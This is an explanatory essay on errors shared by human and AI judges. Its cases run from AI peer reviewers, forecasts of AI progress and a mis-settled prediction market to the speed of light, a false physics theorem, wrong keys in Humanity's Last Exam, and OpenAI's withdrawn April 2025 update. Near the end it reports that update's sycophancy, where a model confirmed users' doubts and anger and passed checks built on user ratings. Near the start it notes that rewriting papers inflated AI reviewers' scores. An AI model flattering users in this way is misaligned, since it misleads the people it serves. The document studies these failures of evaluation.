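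Baumann and colleagues studied papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. A weakness is also easier to exploit when judging is centralised. When the researchers had a language model rewrite 60 papers without adding any new experiments, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and all three reviewing models gave higher scores. They also report that human scores predicted the conference's acceptance decisions better than AI scores did. But people made those decisions, so this comparison measures agreement with people rather than accuracy.

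Suppose nine people are each wrong on 20% of questions, independently. Their majority is wrong only 2% of the time. If a company replaces them with nine AI judges that are all wrong on the same 10% of questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, which is five times as often, even though each judge is more accurate than the person it replaced.

The argument does not hold for questions where all nine people share a misconception. Human error is already centralised there, so the majority is always wrong, and an AI judge that answers even some of those questions correctly catches errors the people miss. Both positions can therefore be correct, which favours adding AI judges to human panels over replacing one with the other. The company should record the AI verdict separately. If it counts as one vote among ten, it can never overturn nine people who agree, and if AI judges outnumber the people,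 the AI judges' shared errors will decide the result.

### What a disagreement can show

When people and an AI judge disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. In Shi and colleagues' data, on items that only the people or only Sonnet got right, Sonnet was right 55% of the time, little better than chance.

Shi and colleagues tried to predict whether to trust the people or the model, mainly from how confident each was. Choosing perfectly between the people and Sonnet would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. Across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human–AI pairings, even the best-performing rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always using whichever of the pair was more accurate overall.

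Disagreement between people and Sonnet is more useful for deciding which items to check. Suppose every item had only two possible answers and a laboratory could establish the right one. Testing only the items on which they disagreed would cover 28% of the collection and find 41% of the human mistakes. A random sample of the same size would find 28%.

This works only if people judge before they see the AI's answer. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, but those who had seen its three best answers were right only 20.6% of the time. A different form of assistance from Gemini was associated with a similar fall, from 36.2% to 21.8%. These were not controlled comparisons, so differences between the groups may have contributed. But in a study by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them.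 If assistance has this effect, it removes the disagreements that the company would have used to decide where to look for errors.

Even with independent verdicts, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in the other 59% of the human mistakes in this example. A company that tests only disagreements will never examine these mistakes, so it also needs to test some of the answers on which people and AI agree.

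## Shared errors that events, measurements and proofs exposed

Researchers can plant an error and see which methods find it, but they can study a real shared error only after something has exposed it. The known cases vary in how widespread the error was, how long it lasted and whether anyone had objected.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Events show whether a forecast was right, whatever the forecasters believed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI and found that nearly every group had underestimated progress. The general public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they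 did so only slightly.

Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In August 2025 Todd joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel, so the median forecast was even further off. Todd also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast for experts, superforecasters and the public, but models had reached 53% a year before the deadline.

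The largest miss concerned unsolved problems in mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had predicted it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

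Todd gives two reasons for having been too cautious. AI had been improving faster since 2024, but in early 2025 nobody could tell whether this would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 10% to 20% as from 2% to 4%. Someone who saw the rise from 2% to 4% and expects equal steps in percentage points will predict that a score of 10% will next reach 12%, when the trend leads to 20%. Other forecasters were using similar charts, which may be why so many missed in the same direction.

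Most of these misses come from one error, underestimating how fast AI would improve. Most forecasters were right, though, to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Some forecasts were too high. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI progressing faster than it did. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. But even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. In the scenario, the largest AI company has an annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and by Todd's figures Anthropic's was around $65 billion. A company collecting forecasts in early 2025 could have found someone who was roughly right about most of these questions, but it had no reliable way to identify that person.

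### A market that a vote settled wrongly

We can check a forecast against events only if whoever settles the question reports the events correctly. In early 2025 the prediction market Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, and about $7 million changed hands. When traders dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote to decide it. Each holder gets votes in proportion to the tokens they have staked, and those who vote with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't.

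In late March the token holders settled the market as "yes", although the two governments had not signed a deal and did not sign one until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own clarification of the rules but gave no refunds, so people who had bet against a deal by the deadline lost their money.

Supporters of the verdict could point to reports in February that the two sides had agreed on terms, so the dispute was partly about what "agree" meant. Many traders objected immediately, so the verdict was not a shared error. But the objections and the missing signatures did not change who was paid. As in the simplest kind of peer prediction, a token holder who expects the others to vote "yes" earns more by voting "yes" too.

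### The speed of light

Scientists can share errors even in measurements. Henrion and Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2012) compared published estimates of physical constants with the best later values. The errors were often much larger than the stated uncertainties suggested.

The speed of light is the best-known example. Since 1983 it has been defined as exactly 299,792.458 kilometres per second, so the errors in earlier estimates are easy to calculate.

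| Estimate | Value (km/s) | Stated uncertainty | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, 1926 | 299,796 | ±4 | +3.5 |
| Mittelstaedt, 1928 | 299,778 | ±10 | −14.5 |
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | ±11 | −18.5 |
| Birge's combined value, 1941 | 299,776 | ±4 | −16.5 |
| Essen, 1950 | 299,792.5 | ±3 | 0.0 |

The American physicist Raymond Birge combined other people's measurements into a recommended value with an uncertainty of 4 km/s. This was much smaller than the uncertainties of the 1928 and 1935 measurements, as it should be if their errors were independent. But both measurements were too low, and the recommended value was wrong by about four times its stated uncertainty. If the ±4 km/s was a standard error, a miss that large should happen about once in 25,000 cases. Physicists of the time often quoted a "probable error" instead, a range with an even chance of containing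 the true value. If Birge did the same, a miss that large should happen about once in 180 cases.

The 1935 team used a rotating mirror and Mittelstaedt used an electrically controlled shutter, so a single faulty instrument can't explain the low values. One suspected cause is that researchers look hard for mistakes when their result differs from the accepted one and stop looking when it agrees. If so, each new measurement depended partly on the previous ones.

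Louis Essen, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, corrected the error with a different technique. He measured the resonance of microwaves inside a metal cylinder, using methods that had grown out of wartime radar. His result came in 1950, nine years after Birge's recommendation. Michelson's 1926 value had been nearly right, and Birge had recommended it in 1929, but he moved away from it as lower results came in.

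### The aether

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light, like sound, needed something to travel through, and they called this medium the aether. Few leading physicists doubted that it existed. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to measure the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and recombined them, which produced a pattern of bright and dark bands. Turning the apparatus by 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern by

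2Lv²/(λc²)

bands, where L is the length of each path, v the Earth's speed through the aether, λ the wavelength of the light and c its speed. With paths of 11 metres, a speed of 30 km/s and yellow-green light, this comes to about 0.4. Michelson and Morley found a shift of less than 0.02, and probably less than 0.01.

The measurement showed that the accepted picture contained an error but did not identify it. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald each kept the aether by proposing that objects moving through it shrink along their direction of motion, just enough to cancel the expected shift. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity made the aether unnecessary in 1905, 18 years after the experiment.

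### A theorem that stood for twenty years

In 2006 the physicists Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel published a theorem about the two Higgs doublet model, which adds a second Higgs field to the standard theory of particle physics. The theorem gives the conditions under which the model's potential energy has a lower limit. Without that limit, the fields could keep falling to lower energies for ever. The paper became a standard reference. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, translated its argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and found that the theorem is false.

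The mistake is easy to make. The potential can be written as

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k)

where K is the overall size of the fields and k describes their relative configuration. For a fixed k with J₄ positive, the K² term wins when K is large, so the energy has a lowest value. That value is −J₂²/(4J₄) if J₂ is negative, and otherwise the energy never falls below zero. If J₄ is zero, the energy has a lower limit as long as J₂ isn't negative. The 2006 paper argued that the whole potential has a lower limit if every k passes this test.

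A potential that passes the test has a lowest energy for each k, but those lowest energies may have no lower limit. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Setting k₁ = cos θ and k₂ = −sin θ, for a small angle θ, gives a lowest energy of about −1/θ². That is about −100 at θ = 0.1 and −10,000 at θ = 0.01, and it keeps falling as θ shrinks. At θ = 0, J₂ and J₄ are both zero, which the test allows. Lean verified that this potential meets the paper's condition and has no lower limit.

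Tooby-Smith found no sign in the literature that anyone had doubted the theorem, so this is the closest case here to an error that every available judge shared. But we can't infer from the lack of published objections that many physicists checked the proof and missed the error. Some probably cited the theorem because others did. The damage also seems small. The theorem fails only for potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and many physicists use only the K² term, for which the paper's conclusions still hold.

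The way the error was found is more worrying than its consequences. Tooby-Smith picked the paper because it was mathematical, looked easy to formalise and seemed unlikely to contain a mistake, and it was one of the first physics research papers that anyone had tried to formalise. Tooby-Smith concludes that there may be many such errors, but the sample is far too small to estimate how many. Even if this were the only serious error in the first ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from 0.3% to 45%.

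### Wrong answers in an exam for AI

Experts write the answer keys used as ground truth, and they can make mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a very difficult test for AI models. According to the research group Epoch AI, its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 specialists at over 500 institutions, who competed for $500,000 in prizes.

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, later compared the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam with published research. About 29% were incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check the answer. Each question's author and reviewers had missed these errors, but other specialists could find them by looking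 up the evidence.

The way the exam's makers chose questions probably increased the share of wrong keys. They kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a model that answers correctly is marked wrong if the key is wrong. Suppose specialists draft 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the model can correctly answer 80% of them. Of the 950 questions with correct keys, the model fails 190, which go into the exam. Nearly all of the 50 with wrong keys also go in, because the model is unlikely to make the same mistake as the question's author. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%.

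Until March 2025, Scale AI, which created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, rewarded people for reporting mistakes in it. About 11 months later, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a check of the whole exam. Subject experts examined each question and its answer, several AI models tried each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. Zhai and colleagues repaired another 1,143 and could not decide about the remaining 689.

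Some of the 1,143 repaired items had a correct answer but an ambiguous question. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose original question or answer had been wrong. Part of this gain may come from the method, because AI models helped to flag errors and suggest repairs. The revision was therefore more likely to correct a wrong answer that models disagreed with than one they shared.

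Zhai and colleagues also found that models' confidence was strongly associated with whether the question or answer key contained an error. A developer could use this to decide which answers to check first. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam among its legacy tests and uses a newer version, HLE-Diamond.

### When the model was right and the experts were wrong

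An AI model exposed similar errors in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems they had already solved, each with an answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. One of the 50 problems requires adapting a calculation about black holes in five dimensions to four dimensions, then solving the resulting equations numerically.

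OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several of the problems wrong. When Chandra and colleagues took its answers back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, Astra's answers to all the disputed problems were right. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

This is direct evidence that a model can almost immediately correct experts on questions within their own speciality. Only the specialist and perhaps a few colleagues had seen each unpublished solution, so the mistakes were not widely shared. But a company that had used those solutions as the answer key would have penalized the model for its correct answers.

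Astra's disagreement led the experts to redo the calculation, and the corrected calculation settled the question. This worked because an expert who has been told where to look can check a physics calculation step by step. But if Astra and the specialist had made the same mistake on a problem, no disagreement would have prompted a re-examination, and the problem would still count as solved. Such shared mistakes are more likely because some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

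### An update that users preferred

The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had passed most of the company's checks. OpenAI reports that its standard tests generally looked good. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

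OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of those who tried this one said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update because users had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

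OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, it was convinced that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Testers were the first to warn of this failure, followed by a much larger number of users and staff. No measurement or proof exposed it. Not every judge shared the error, but the company's method of combining judgments let the others outweigh those who had noticed it. A rating of a single reply records whether the user liked it, not whether someone would be better off after weeks of having their doubts and anger confirmed.

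OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block releases based on testers' impressions, even when the numbers look good. The tests help against a failure the company now knows about. Testers' impressions could catch unfamiliar failures, as long as some tester notices something wrong.

### The errors that nobody has exposed

We know of all these errors because something exposed them, so they show that shared errors occur but not how many remain. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, discusses a similar problem with reports of AI solving open questions in mathematics. People announce the successes and not the failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator".

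The exposed errors are also unlikely to be typical of shared errors. Forecasts about test scores can be checked on a set date, and proofs can be checked by computer. Beliefs that no event, instrument or proof bears on could be wrong just as often and would never appear in the record. Dissent probably makes exposure more likely, since an objection gives people a reason to look. If so, errors that someone had questioned are over-represented in the record, and shared errors go unnoticed more often than it suggests.

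It also makes exposure look faster than it is. Suppose new shared errors arise at a steady rate, and each has the same chance of being exposed every year, so that the average error lasts 100 years. Only about 9% of the errors that arose in the past 20 years will have been exposed. Those took about six and a half years on average, because any that need more than 20 years are still hidden. A historian who looked only at the exposed cases would underestimate the average lifetime by a factor of about 15.

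Adamczewski and Bloom's remedy is to fix a list of problems in advance and report the result for every one. Researchers looking for shared errors could likewise choose claims before anyone suspects them, then check them all. The revision of Humanity's Last Exam came close to this by examining every item, although more than a quarter remained undecided. Tooby-Smith's case is also less affected by selection bias than most, because nobody chose the paper for being doubtful.
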